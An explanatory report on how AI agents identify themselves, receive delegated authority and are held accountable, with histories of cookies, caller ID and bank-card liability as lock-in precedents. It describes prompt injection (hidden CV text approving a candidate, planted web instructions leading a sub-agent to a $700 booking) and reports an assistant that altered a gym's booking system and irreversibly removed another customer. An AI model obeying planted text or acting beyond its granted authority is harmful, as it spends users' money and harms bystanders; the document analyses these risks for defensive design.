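# Identity, delegated authority and accountability for AI agents: how early design choices become norms

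## What identity, authority and accountability mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that acts through software tools to pursue a goal someone has given it. People and companies use agents to book travel, buy goods, write and run code, and send messages. How well agents work depends on how they identify themselves to the parties they deal with, how much authority they receive and what limits it, and who is accountable when they cause harm.

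The term has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an association of large AI developers, gives a working description close to the one above. It covers assistants that connect to outside services, browsing agents that move around the open web, and coding agents that work inside a programmer's own tools. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) distinguish agents from earlier software in two ways. Unlike a chatbot, which interacts only with its user, an agent also acts on the world outside the conversation, for instance on a flight-booking site. It can also work from incomplete instructions, whereas a conventional program needs exact ones. The request "Book me a hotel near the conference" leaves out the price, the cancellation terms and what counts as near, so the agent makes those decisions instead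 of the user.

Several parties have a stake in any such decision. The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The *developer* builds the agent or the model underneath it. The *deployer* puts the agent to use, as a travel company does when it offers its customers a booking agent that runs on another firm's model. The *receiving service* is the website, program or business that the agent contacts, and it must decide whether to accept the agent's request. One firm can hold several of these roles. For example, a company that uses its own agent to buy office supplies is both principal and deployer.

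An agent can also hand part of its task to another agent, called a *sub-agent*, and the Frontier Model Forum describes systems with deep layers of them. A hotel's booking site may then be dealing with software two or three steps removed from the person who wanted a room. Identifying which agent acted takes some care, because one product may be running for many customers at once. Chan and colleagues use the word *instance* for the agent as it runs for one user, with its own history, memory and tools. Two instances of the same product can behave differently and may deserve different treatment. AI agents are not legal entities, so a human or a corporation has to answer for what each instance does.

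### Authentication, authorization and audit

Computer security already has words for most of what a receiving service needs to know. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, separate three functions. *Authentication* confirms the identity of whoever is making a request. *Authorization* determines which actions and resources are open to that identity. *Auditability* means that all the parties can inspect the claims and credentials involved and verify that nobody has altered them. (A *credential* is data that an agent presents to prove its identity or authority; a *token* is a credential issued for limited use.)

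Authentication, authorization and audit roughly correspond to three tasks at a bank. A clerk authenticates a customer by looking at their passport. Authorization means checking that the account holder has signed a form allowing this customer to withdraw money. The ledger entry, which both sides can consult a year later, serves the audit. Completing one of these tasks does not complete the others. For example, a website might identify exactly which agent is calling but have no way to tell whether the agent's principal wants the purchase.

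The Frontier Model Forum notes that standard frameworks for managing logins assume a single authenticated principal, either a human or a fixed machine identity. Agents fit this assumption poorly because an agent's request involves both the software that acts and the person it acts for. South and colleagues therefore want a third party to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent represents a specific human user, and that the agent has permission for the specific action.

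Without that link, an organisation can find the agent at fault and still not know whose agent it was. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three ways this can happen: the agent worked through an account that several people share, it served many people and the logs omit who ordered which task, or the organisation's identity system never tied it to an accountable owner.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

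Authorization rests on an older distinction between *capability*, which is what a system is able to do, and *authority*, which is the legitimate right to do it. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a working draft by Bucci and Lu from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, centres on this distinction. An automated system can only exercise authority it has received from a principal who holds the right to act, or who received that right from someone else.

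Among people, professional norms and the prospect of having to explain oneself keep capability separate from authority. A human assistant with the boss's credit card could use it to book a holiday but knows not to, and can ask when unsure. Software lacks this background, so designers have to build in the distinction through access controls and checks at the moment of action. Where those controls are missing or patchy, Bucci and Lu write, "capability and authority collapse", and the system acts up to the limit of what it can do.

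A *grant* is the authority that a principal hands over, and its *scope* is the set of actions, amounts and times it covers. Under the rule of *attenuation*, authority may shrink but never grow as it passes from one agent to the next. An *approval* is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive step or of a wider grant. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the technical work, Zhou and Zhang (2026) caution that being able to invoke a tool does not mean an agent has permission to invoke it. They also caution that an agent that finishes a task may have exceeded its authority along the way, because different routes to the same goal touch different data and have different side effects.

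In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that made changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer, who had no part in the arrangement, from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. It achieved what its user had requested, but in a way the user had not explicitly approved.

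In that case the agent exceeded its authority while pursuing its own user's goal. An agent can also pursue someone else's goal. In *prompt injection*, an attacker places text where an agent will read it, so that the agent follows the text's instructions instead of its principal's. The text can be in a web page, an email or a document, so the attacker needs no access to the agent itself.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate whose CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it for interview. He explains that the model is vulnerable because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between instructions and data. Older software had a similar flaw called SQL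 injection, in which a database executes an attacker's input as a command, but programmers could restore the boundary completely. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever be able to do this for prompt injection.

An agent still has to read things to be useful, and what it reads should affect what it does. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between informing a decision and authorising one. A trusted company directory may supply the right address for a report, but that does not let the directory authorise sending the report to anybody else.

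### The $700 hotel room

Suppose a traveller lets an agent spend up to $800 on a trip. The agent gives the hotel booking to a sub-agent and sets a $300 limit, but only in the sub-agent's written instructions. The sub-agent's payment credential works for any amount up to $800. While comparing hotels, the sub-agent opens a web page where someone has planted new instructions. It follows them and books a $700 non-refundable room. The hotel's site takes the payment and confirms the booking, leaving the traveller $100 for the rest of the trip.

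This set-up is plausible. South and colleagues describe almost the same one, in which a user gives a holiday-booking agent credit card details and a budget in its prompt. They object that the budget then limits spending only as long as the AI system behaves reliably and nobody attacks it.

The hotel might have dealt with the traveller, the agent, the sub-agent or the company that runs them. Which one depends largely on what the sub-agent presented at the booking site, and the hotel may have seen only an ordinary browser session with a name and a working card.

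Another question is whether the purchase was within authority. The $700 price was below the traveller's limit but more than twice the $300 limit the agent passed on. The hotel could not have read the $300 figure where it was recorded.

The remaining question is who bears the loss. It could be the traveller, the developer, the deployer, the hotel or whoever planted the text, who may be impossible to find. The size of the loss is also open to argument. It is $700 if the traveller has no use for the room, and perhaps $400 if the traveller stays there and would have paid $300 anyway. Because the room is non-refundable, the traveller also needs *recourse*, meaning a practical way to stop, reverse or contest the booking or to get compensation for it. The three questions also affect each other. A hotel that could not have learned about the $300 limit is in a different position from one that read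 the limit and took the $700 anyway.

### Why these are design choices

If David C is right, the sub-agent's vulnerability to planted text is close to a fact about the technology, but the rest of the case depends on design and contract choices. With the same model, web page and hotel, a different login method could change what the hotel knows, applying the $300 limit at a different point could make the payment fail, and different contracts could make somebody else pay. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treated these matters as undecided. It invited public comment on identification, authentication, authorization, auditing and prompt injection under separate headings. One of its questions was how to limit an agent to the least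 access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do.

One way to handle identity is for the agent to use the traveller's own login, so that it appears to the service as the traveller. This is *impersonation*. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a later post that draws on those public comments, calls sharing credentials with agents a common pattern that leaves gaps in accountability. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how easy this has become, since the agent can take control of a browser in which the user has already logged in. The alternative is *delegation*, in which the agent has its own identifier and credentials, bound to the traveller's identity, and the records show both. Delegation need not reveal the traveller's identity to every website. Chan and colleagues point out that it could be available only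 to authorised parties, for example when someone takes legal action.

Delegation is more readily available to companies than to consumers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* finds that mature standards can already close the gaps inside an organisation, and NIST agrees that many business uses fit existing methods. For consumers, though, NIST says work on credentials that tie an agent to its user is still in its early phases. A company can choose delegation for its purchasing agent today, while a traveller may find that the hotel's site doesn't support it.

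The spending limit can stay in the sub-agent's instructions, as in the example. Plain language is easy to write and can carry nuance, but South and colleagues conclude that it is not reliable enough to be the only safeguard. The limit can instead go into a record outside the model that another party checks. Google's Agent Payments Protocol works this way, according to *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. A signed "Intent Mandate" records the user's instructions, such as a price limit, a preferred merchant or refundability, and a "Cart Mandate" confirms the specific purchase. Somebody must then compare the two. A proposal published in Fortune in August 2026 would have the retailer do this at checkout and would keep any authority passed to another agent within the original limit.

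This kind of check could easily have handled $300 or "refundable only", but it would have handled "somewhere pleasant but not extravagant" less well. South and colleagues concede that formal permission rules handle open-ended tasks poorly, so some of a traveller's wishes will probably still be expressed in words that only the model interprets.

Companies have taken the opposite position to adjudicators on who bears the loss when an AI system makes a mistake. In March 2026 the American retailer Target changed its terms so that any order placed by its new AI shopping assistant counts as authorised by the customer, even when the assistant makes a mistake, according to Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* (2026). Air Canada similarly argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot had given out, but it lost. As South and colleagues recount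 the decision, the chatbot was part of the airline's own digital infrastructure, so the airline was responsible for what it told the public. In both cases the seller ran the assistant, whereas the traveller's agent comes from a third company, so neither precedent fits it neatly.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that businesses were negotiating liability for unintended purchases company by company, with no common standard. One interviewee doubted that a merchant's terms would settle the matter in practice. If his agent bought an unwanted blazer from the Gap, he expected to complain to the Gap and ask for a refund.

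## How an early design choice becomes the norm

A traveller who lets an agent log in with the traveller's own password decides how one trip is booked. If most agents work that way for several years, hotels, payment companies and courts will adapt to it, and switching to separate agent credentials will cost far more than starting with them would have. *Lock-in* occurs when changing an established choice costs more than most of those who depend on it are willing to pay.

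Four processes make an early design choice harder to replace. Some systems become more useful as more people adopt them. People tend to keep a product's default settings. Engineers build later systems on top of the first one. Lawmakers, judges and companies write rules and contracts that treat current practice as normal.

### Returns that grow with adoption

*Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, gives the example of railway track. A railway gains more from using a gauge when more of its connecting lines use the same one. A technology can also improve with use, as when engineers learn from the faults of the first aircraft of a new type.

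The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out the consequences of this in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and the better-known *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, two systems, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Each user picks one system and keeps it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each system also becomes more useful to a new user as more people choose it.

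Suppose a user prefers system B to system A. A is worth a + s·nA to this user and B is worth b + s·nB, where nA and nB are the numbers of existing users, s is the benefit per existing user, and b is larger than a. The user chooses A when a + s·nA exceeds b + s·nB, which happens when A's lead, nA − nB, exceeds (b − a)/s. If the preference for B is worth 10 and each existing user adds 0.5, the user is indifferent at a lead of 20 and chooses A at 21. Every later user also chooses A, so its lead can only grow.

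Until then, each arrival is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical appendix, treats this as a gambler's-ruin problem, in which a running total that goes up or down by one with each coin toss eventually reaches one of two fixed barriers. The table shows the results for the numbers above, assuming users who prefer A feel as strongly as users who prefer B.

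| A's lead over B | What a user who prefers B gains by choosing A | Chance that A takes all later users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −10 | 50% |
| 7 | −6.5 | 67% |
| 14 | −3 | 83% |
| 21 | +0.5 | 100% |
| 100 | +40 | 100% |

With these numbers it takes 441 users on average to reach a barrier. If A wins at that point, the count is 231 to 210. A has only 52% of the users, so the race would look close to an observer, although in the model the outcome is already settled. The table also shows that delay raises the subsidy needed to bring the next B-preferring user back to B, from slightly above 0.5 at a lead of 21 to more than 40 at a lead of 100. Arthur (1983) adds that a government would find it hard to keep both systems in use this way, since a small subsidy does nothing and a large one can drive out the leader instead.

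In the model, the winning system need not be the better one. But the model leaves out much of what real buyers and sellers do. Its users cannot wait, coordinate, or use both systems, and no company owns and promotes either one. Arthur also described cases without lock-in. If the benefits of adoption level off, both systems can survive. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market until the 1920s because they suited different grades of cotton, and manufacturers had access to different grades.

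He thought the most common real case did not exactly fit any of his models. In that case, people adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and by the time conditions change, users and machinery have adapted to the old choice. This case probably matters most for agents. Lending an agent a password may be reasonable while the user watches it fill in a form, but is much less reasonable once the agent works unattended overnight.

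### Why people keep the default

A *default* is the option that applies unless someone chooses another. Defaults can persist even when switching takes seconds and other people's choices make no difference, so they need a different explanation from Arthur's.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. Each dataset compared opt-out, where an option applies unless people refuse it, with opt-in. Opt-out raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, it raised uptake by about 27 percentage points.

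They distinguish three reasons why a default might work. People may read it as a recommendation (*endorsement*), may treat it as something they already have and would lose by switching (*endowment*), or may leave it alone to save effort (*ease*). Defaults that worked through endorsement or endowment had larger effects, and so did defaults in consumer decisions.

The results varied widely around the average. Of the 58 datasets, 46 showed a significant positive effect, ten showed no significant effect and two showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. About 98% of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than sampling error. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) points out that accounting for the study characteristics and theoretical factors in that analysis reduced the variance by only 6.7%. It also lists cases where defaults failed in vaccination, organ donation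 and financial decisions.

Journals may also publish mainly the successes. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing, but they warn that tests for this bias are unreliable when results vary so much. There is more reason for concern about nudges in general, which include defaults, reminders and redesigned letters. Nudges in academic journals raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, against 1.4 points in trials by government nudge units, and selective publication could explain the whole gap. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues against using any single figure, because hundreds of studies with different methods, outcomes and populations cannot all share one effect size.

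A company that ships an agent with approval requests switched on therefore can't use the 27 points to predict how many customers will leave them on, but it can reasonably expect the default to matter. Because the company controls the setting, it can turn approval requests on or off for a very large number of people with one software update, so a popular default is not automatically locked in. Whether the company would want to change it often depends on who else has come to rely on it.

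### What others build on top

When a company builds on an existing system, it relies on how that system actually behaves, including behaviour that the original designers regard as a flaw. Its customers then rely on that behaviour too. Fixing the flaw may break products whose owners took no part in the original decision, and each new layer adds more people with a reason to object. Arthur's British example is the railway wagon. In 1915 Thorstein Veblen mocked the "silly little bobtail carriages" of British goods traffic. They had been adequate when the railways adopted them, but by the time Veblen wrote, the sidings, terminals and handling equipment all fitted small wagons, so a single firm gained little by buying a large one.

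Law can have a similar effect. A judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care will usually look at what comparable companies do. Common practice then becomes a safe choice, which gives the next company a reason to copy it. Contracts add to this when they allocate losses according to the procedures in use when they are signed. But courts can decide that following common practice was not enough. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a US case from 1932, two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm that radio warnings would have helped them avoid. The appeals court held the tugs' owners liable even though few tugs then carried reliable radios, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a precaution.

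### Third-party cookies, 1994 to 2026

Web browsers and servers originally kept no memory between requests, so an online shop could not tell that two clicks came from the same customer. Netscape solved this in September 1994 with the *cookie*, a small piece of data that a site sends to the browser and the browser returns on the next visit. A page can also load images from other sites, which can set their own cookies, called *third-party cookies*. An advertising company whose images appear on thousands of pages can use these cookies to follow one browser across all of them.

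A small group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes many internet standards, began work on a formal cookie standard in December 1995 and identified the tracking problem two months later. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Kristol and Montulli, 1997), the resulting standard, called a request "unverifiable" if the user had no chance to review its address before it was sent, as with an image that loads automatically. It barred browsers from using such requests to start or continue a session with an unrelated site. Browser makers could let users override this rule, "so long as these override options default to 'off'".

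Netscape and Microsoft left third-party cookies on. They were giving their browsers away and selling server software, so their paying customers were largely companies that ran websites, and many of those wanted targeted advertising. Advertising networks had also grown while the standard was being prepared. DoubleClick incorporated in January 1996, a month after the group writing the standard started. The text was nearly complete after seven months but took another seven to be published. By then, in February 1997, advertising networks were common and had built their business on the setting that browser makers were now supposed to switch off. The rule still allowed advertisements, but it threatened the tracking that made some of them more valuable.

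WebSideStory, a web analytics firm, reported in 2001 that users had rejected fewer than 1% of cookies in over a billion page views. This is weak evidence of consent, since many users did not know cookies existed and many sites barely worked without them.

A revised cookie standard in October 2000 used a new message header to avoid a conflict between the two main browsers. During the changeover, sites would have had the added burden of sending both the old and new headers, while few browsers understood the new one. Hardly anybody switched, and *Standardized cookies never took off*, on daniel.haxx.se, describes a web that still used Netscape's original method years later. The IETF eventually wrote a standard based on the cookies that sites actually used. Its notice of approval for the latest revision, *Protocol Action*, describes cookies as having "many historical infelicities that degrade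 their security and privacy" but still being widely used.

Google announced in January 2020 that Chrome would phase out third-party cookies within two years. It then had to design substitutes for advertisers and persuade regulators that it was not merely strengthening its own advertising business. Fortune (2024) reports that Google dropped one substitute after digital rights campaigners criticized it, and that intervention by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) led to a further delay in mid-2022. By then, a privacy improvement could look like harm to competition because the regulator had to compare it with a market that already relied on cookies.

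According to Plausible, a web analytics company, Chrome restricted third-party cookies for 1% of users in January 2024, and Google dropped the universal phase-out that July and a plan to ask each user in April 2025. The CMA's case page, *Investigation into Google's 'Privacy Sandbox' browser changes*, records that the CMA then consulted on releasing Google from its commitments. In October 2025, Chavez announced in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* that Google would retire most of the substitutes, citing low adoption. A Chrome developer notice, *PSA*, said the 1% would get their third-party cookies back.

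As of 2026, according to the consent-software company Cookiebot, Safari and Firefox block third-party cookies by default and Chrome allows them. Nearly thirty years after the 1997 standard, the most widely used browser still has the opposite default to the one in the standard. Two of its competitors changed theirs while working with the same websites, so technical lock-in alone is unlikely to explain the difference. It depends more on who would have lost money. Law also seems to shape what Chrome offers. Cubbins (2026) reported in August that a new Chrome setting, which tells sites not to sell or share a user's data, would probably appear only where the law requires it.

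### Caller identity

When telephone companies began to sell caller identification in the late 1980s, the caller's exchange supplied the number and the other networks accepted it without checking. This was sensible among a small number of regulated companies. Internet telephony later allowed far more businesses to place calls into the network, and some of them let customers enter any number as their own, so a fraudster could appear to be calling from the victim's bank.

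The repair is called STIR/SHAKEN. The phone company where a call starts checks what it knows about the caller and attaches a digital signature, which the company at the other end verifies. The signature has three levels. At the top level, the first company vouches that it knows the customer and that the customer may use the number. At the middle level, it knows the customer but can't vouch for their right to use the number. At the lowest level, it vouches only for where the call entered its network. In the terms of the previous section, the middle level authenticates the caller without establishing the caller's authority to use the number.

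The IETF published the core signing standards in February 2018. In December 2019, Congress passed a law requiring their use. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, gave large providers until 30 June 2021 to comply and many small ones longer. The FCC valued the benefits of ending illegal and unwanted robocalls at $13.5 billion a year, including $10.5 billion from preventing fraud. Phone companies had to buy or build signing systems and obtain certificates, and Congress barred them from adding a separate charge for this to consumers' bills.

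The mandate applied to the parts of the network that use internet technology. A signed call that passes through an older exchange usually loses its signature, even when the companies at both ends have paid for the upgrade. TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, found in its 2024 counts that fewer than half of calls still had a signature on arrival. A valid signature also does not guarantee that the caller is honest, since a fraudster who rents a number legitimately can get the top level.

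The caller-identity case is closer to lock-in than the cookie case, because a phone company that upgraded early got little benefit until the other companies handling its customers' calls had upgraded too. Most large companies started upgrading only when they faced a legal deadline, more than thirty years after the service began.

### Bank cards and the burden of proof

Cash machines allow a comparison between two liability rules. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson studied how banks' systems had failed. He found that thieves stole cards from the post, bank staff abused their access, and people read PINs over customers' shoulders and copied account numbers from discarded receipts. Few cases involved clever code-breaking.

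American and British banks dealt with disputed withdrawals differently. After a 1980 court ruling in favour of a Citibank customer, and under the Federal Reserve's Regulation E, American banks had to refund the customer unless they could show that the customer had authorised the withdrawal. British banks tended to insist that their systems could not be wrong, which left customers to prove a fault in machinery they could not inspect.

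The American rule attracted false claims, as one would expect. Anderson reported an estimate that they cost the average US bank about $15,000 a year, a small sum for a bank. In a later paper, *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), he added that American banks suffered less fraud than European banks although they spent less on security. He argued that a bank that has to cover fraud losses has a reason to find out how the fraud happens. British banks could reject complaints instead, so they became careless.

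This comparison can't isolate the effect of the rule, because the countries differ in many other ways and it relied partly on what practitioners told him. Later events also complicate the explanation, since strong consumer protection did not keep American card technology ahead. British banks completed their move to chip cards with PINs in 2006, whereas the American card networks waited until October 2015 to shift fraud losses onto shops and banks that had not adopted chips. Still, the explanation fits what is known about both countries in the 1980s. The rule itself also turned out to be changeable, as British regulations from 2009 required payment providers to prove that a customer had authorised a disputed payment.

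### The case against strong lock-in

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think stories like these prove less than people suppose. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they separate three situations. In the first, an early choice shapes the outcome but does no harm, as with the side of the road on which a country drives. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but only in light of information nobody had at the time. In the third, people keep a worse system although a better one is known and worth the cost of switching. Only the third is an economic failure that somebody could have corrected, and they argue that convincing examples of it are rare.

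The other side's favourite example was the QWERTY keyboard. Arthur (1983) called it manifestly inefficient for touch-typing. He reported a claim that the rival Dvorak layout, from 1932, was 35% faster, and described how employers bought QWERTY machines, typists learned the layout and teachers taught it. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) re-examined the typing trials. The US Navy study behind the best-known claims had serious flaws, and August Dvorak seems to have been involved in it. A better-controlled government study in 1956 found no case for retraining typists. If Dvorak was hardly better, typists lost little by staying with QWERTY.

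They also dispute the assumption that nobody can act on behalf of a better system. Its owner can lend it out, sell it below cost or compensate early users, then profit once it has spread.

Web encryption is evidence that an early norm can be reversed. For two decades most web traffic travelled unencrypted, so anyone along the route could read or alter it. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, began issuing free encryption certificates in late 2015. By its figures, less than 40% of page loads were encrypted at that time, rising to 58% by June 2017 and 81% by February 2020. Free certificates removed much of the cost. Google's Chrome browser put pressure on the remaining sites by labelling unencrypted pages "Not secure", a warning it extended to all such pages in July 2018.

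A site could encrypt its own traffic without waiting for other sites, and it got the security benefit immediately. Browsers still opened unencrypted pages during the changeover, so nobody was cut off. The cookie revision of 2000 gave websites extra work and almost no immediate benefit, and a phone company's signatures are useful only if other companies preserve them. These differences predict the outcomes better than the old system's age or market share. Even with these advantages, encryption took a long time to spread, and it needed both a charity and a dominant browser maker to push for it.

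Liebowitz and Margolis's argument is weaker where the people who choose a system are not the people it harms, because it depends on someone being able to profit from an improvement. Netscape had little to gain from blocking cookies for users who paid nothing, and a British bank in the 1980s had little to gain from investigating losses that it could leave with its customers. Those systems may have suited the companies that chose them well.

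### Is agent software on the same path?

Some researchers think agents are about to repeat this history. In *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, Morabito and Tatipamula (2026) warn of "agentic ossification", in which companies lock in methods for identity, communication and safety before anybody understands their long-term effects. They are mainly concerned with robots, vehicles and medical devices, where a model or its software tools may change within weeks but the machine has to run for years or decades, often under a safety certificate that makes each change expensive.

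The warning that early design choices become norms rests on precedent. Makers of internet-connected cameras and video recorders shipped them with fixed passwords that owners could not change, and attackers later assembled the devices into the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Security protocols proved hard to revise once equipment across the internet depended on them. These precedents make the warning plausible, but they do not measure how hard it is to change agents today. One of the examples, QUIC, also counts against it. Google developed this method for moving data across the internet as a company project, but its proprietary start did not prevent significant redesign during the years of standardisation before it became a shared standard.

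The argument applies only partly to an agent that books hotels. Its developer can replace the software overnight, but agreements between companies, the login systems of the services that receive its requests, and users' habits change more slowly.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) gives a more concrete case of later systems inheriting an early design. Since the 1960s, operating systems have organised running programs as *processes*, which separate programs from one another and limit how much memory and processor time each can use. A process includes no representation of a goal, or of authority that belongs to a goal. Virtual machines and containers, the packages in which companies now run much of their software, inherited that gap. An operating system can therefore stop an agent from using too much memory, but it has no built-in way to detect that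 a $700 booking falls outside the agent's task. Foster describes new abstractions in computing as additions to the old ones, and does not present this gap as lock-in. On that view, engineers could add a layer for goals and authority without replacing the existing layers.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios of gradual AI harm for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects path dependence and lock-in to shape the use of AI, but also public mobilisation and counter-mobilisation, so trajectories may branch or reverse. The paper does not test agent systems, but its argument fits the history of cookies, where public pressure contributed to new privacy controls even though Chrome kept its default.

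There is less direct evidence about agents. NIST found that people commonly share credentials with agents, but a common practice may still be easy to change. Evidence of lock-in would have to come from switching, such as websites that would rather receive separate agent credentials but continue to accept borrowed logins because most agents offer nothing else. In Arthur's terms, those websites would prefer B but choose A. It would also help to know how hard it is to switch. Coding agents may make switching easier than it was for phone companies, since much of the work is rewriting connections between programs.

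Borrowed logins have a head start because they work on any site that already accepts a human customer's password, whereas a separate agent credential is useful only where the site recognises it. This advantage doesn't depend on network effects among agents. But a hotel could start accepting agent credentials tomorrow and still let everyone else log in as before, much as websites moved to encryption one at a time. Such gradual adoption would be harder where agents hire sub-agents, because proof of the traveller's $300 limit reaches the hotel only if every system on the way passes it on, as with a signature on a phone call.

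Liability terms are easier to rewrite than software, as Target showed when it made customers responsible for its shopping assistant's mistakes. If such terms spread, the British banks' experience suggests that companies could have less reason to investigate their agents' errors, because customers would pay for them. Companies would then have fewer records that anyone could use to show that the terms need to change.

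## How an agent identifies itself, and what that reveals about its user

A log of an agent's mistake is of limited use until someone can work out which agent made it. In the case of the $700 hotel room, "which agent" could mean several things. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 papers, standards, regulations and industry reports, distinguishes the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the delegated role.

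| What the name refers to | In the hotel booking | A question it helps to answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The trained model underneath the sub-agent | Which other products may follow planted text in the same way? |
| Configured agent | The hotel-booking sub-agent, with its instructions and payment tool | Who gave it a credential that works up to $800? |
| Running process | The program that visited the hotel's site that afternoon | Which log contains the page with the planted text? |
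| Delegated role | "Acting for this traveller, hotels only, up to $300" | Did anyone allow a $700 booking? |

Each of these needs its own kind of evidence. For a model, engineers can compute a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the numbers the model learned in training. Many developers also publish a model card, which describes the training data, intended uses and test results. But Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model card is only a disclosure and doesn't prove that a company is running the model it describes. For a configured agent, the deployer can hash the system prompt, the standing instructions it wrote. A process can hold a certificate, and a delegated role needs a token that carries the authority.

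An instance runs for a single user, but a running process can serve several in turn. If a process serves forty travellers, its certificate narrows the search for the user to forty people.

Some agents may not need a lasting name. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoulAuth* that a program that exists for a single request can work under the identity of the application that started it. An assistant that runs for years does need one, because its passwords, software and host machine will all change, and old records must still point to the same agent. They are most concerned that a login could succeed but the system could attribute it to the wrong agent. Their own software only partly meets their design, with gaps in how it attributes past events.

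NIST's concept paper from February left open whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only as long as a task. The hotel case suggests a mixture. The sub-agent could use a credential that expires within minutes, provided that the company that ran it keeps a lasting record of whose task it was doing.

### Borrowed logins and separate identities

Impersonation, in which the sub-agent uses the traveller's own login, is convenient at first because the site needs no changes and the traveller keeps the saved card and loyalty points. In a dispute, however, the hotel can't tell from its log whether the traveller or the agent made the booking. Security engineers call the missing property *non-repudiation*, which means that a party can't credibly deny something it did. Without it, a dishonest traveller can blame the agent for a room they regret, and even an honest traveller can't prove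 that the agent booked it. The traveller also can't cut the agent off without changing the password, which breaks every other tool that relies on it.

NIST criticised several versions of this practice in August 2026. One is to install an agent on an employee's computer under the employee's own account. The agent can then do nearly anything the employee can, and its commands look like the employee's. Another is to give the agent a long-lived *API key*, a string of characters that gives any program access to a service. The key does not prove identity, since anyone who copies it can use it, and people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. NIST also warned that agents can use a feature meant for clarifying questions to ask users for passwords in the middle of a task.

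It recommends delegation instead, in which the agent has its own credentials. These should expire quickly and work only for the intended service. They can also require *proof of possession*, which means the agent must show that it holds a secret key matching the token, so a stolen token is useless by itself. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. On 27 October it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), having said in August that its next post would cover principles for durable agent identity.

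NIST expects consumers to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one. But users may have better reasons than convenience for not wanting their agent to have a separate identity. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, mentions people who need an agent to use websites because of a disability. If the agent announces itself, every site it visits learns something about how that person uses the web. Sites also have a commercial reason to treat agents less favourably than people, since an agent that compares prices and pays never looks at an advertisement or an offer to upgrade. This conflict is part of the background to Perplexity's refusal to identify its shopping agent to Amazon. An agent that uses its user's login therefore spares the user some unwanted attention, though it makes disputes harder to settle.

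### The user-agent string

Browsers have long identified themselves with the *user-agent string*, a line of text sent with each request that gives the browser's name and version. An agent's developer can put the agent's name there instead. Nobody vouches for the text, and a website can do little more than compare it with a list of known names.

The history of the user-agent string is a small example of the lock-in described earlier. In the 1990s, some sites sent more elaborate pages only to browsers whose string contained "Mozilla", the code name of Netscape's browser. Microsoft added the word to Internet Explorer's string so that its users would get those pages too, and other browser makers did the same. Chrome's string still begins with "Mozilla/5.0".

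An agent can send a misleading user-agent string without anyone intending to deceive. For example, an agent that operates an ordinary copy of Chrome will normally send Chrome's string. Some operators publish the range of internet addresses their agents use, so that a site can check the address as well as the name. This works reasonably well for an agent running in the operator's data centre, but not for one running on the traveller's laptop, because it uses the traveller's address.

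### Signed web requests

*Web Bot Auth*, which an IETF working group took up in 2025, replaces the bare claim with a digital signature. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard location on its own web domain. When the agent contacts a hotel's site, its software uses the private key to sign a few facts about the request, including the name of the hotel's site, when the signature was made and when it expires. The site fetches the public key from the operator's domain and uses it to check the signature.

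If it does, the hotel knows that somebody with the operator's private key signed a request for this site within the last few minutes. Because the signature covers the site's name, a dishonest site can't collect signatures and present them elsewhere. Someone who intercepts a request might still replay it to the same site before it expires, unless the signature includes a one-time number and the site keeps a record of the numbers it has received.

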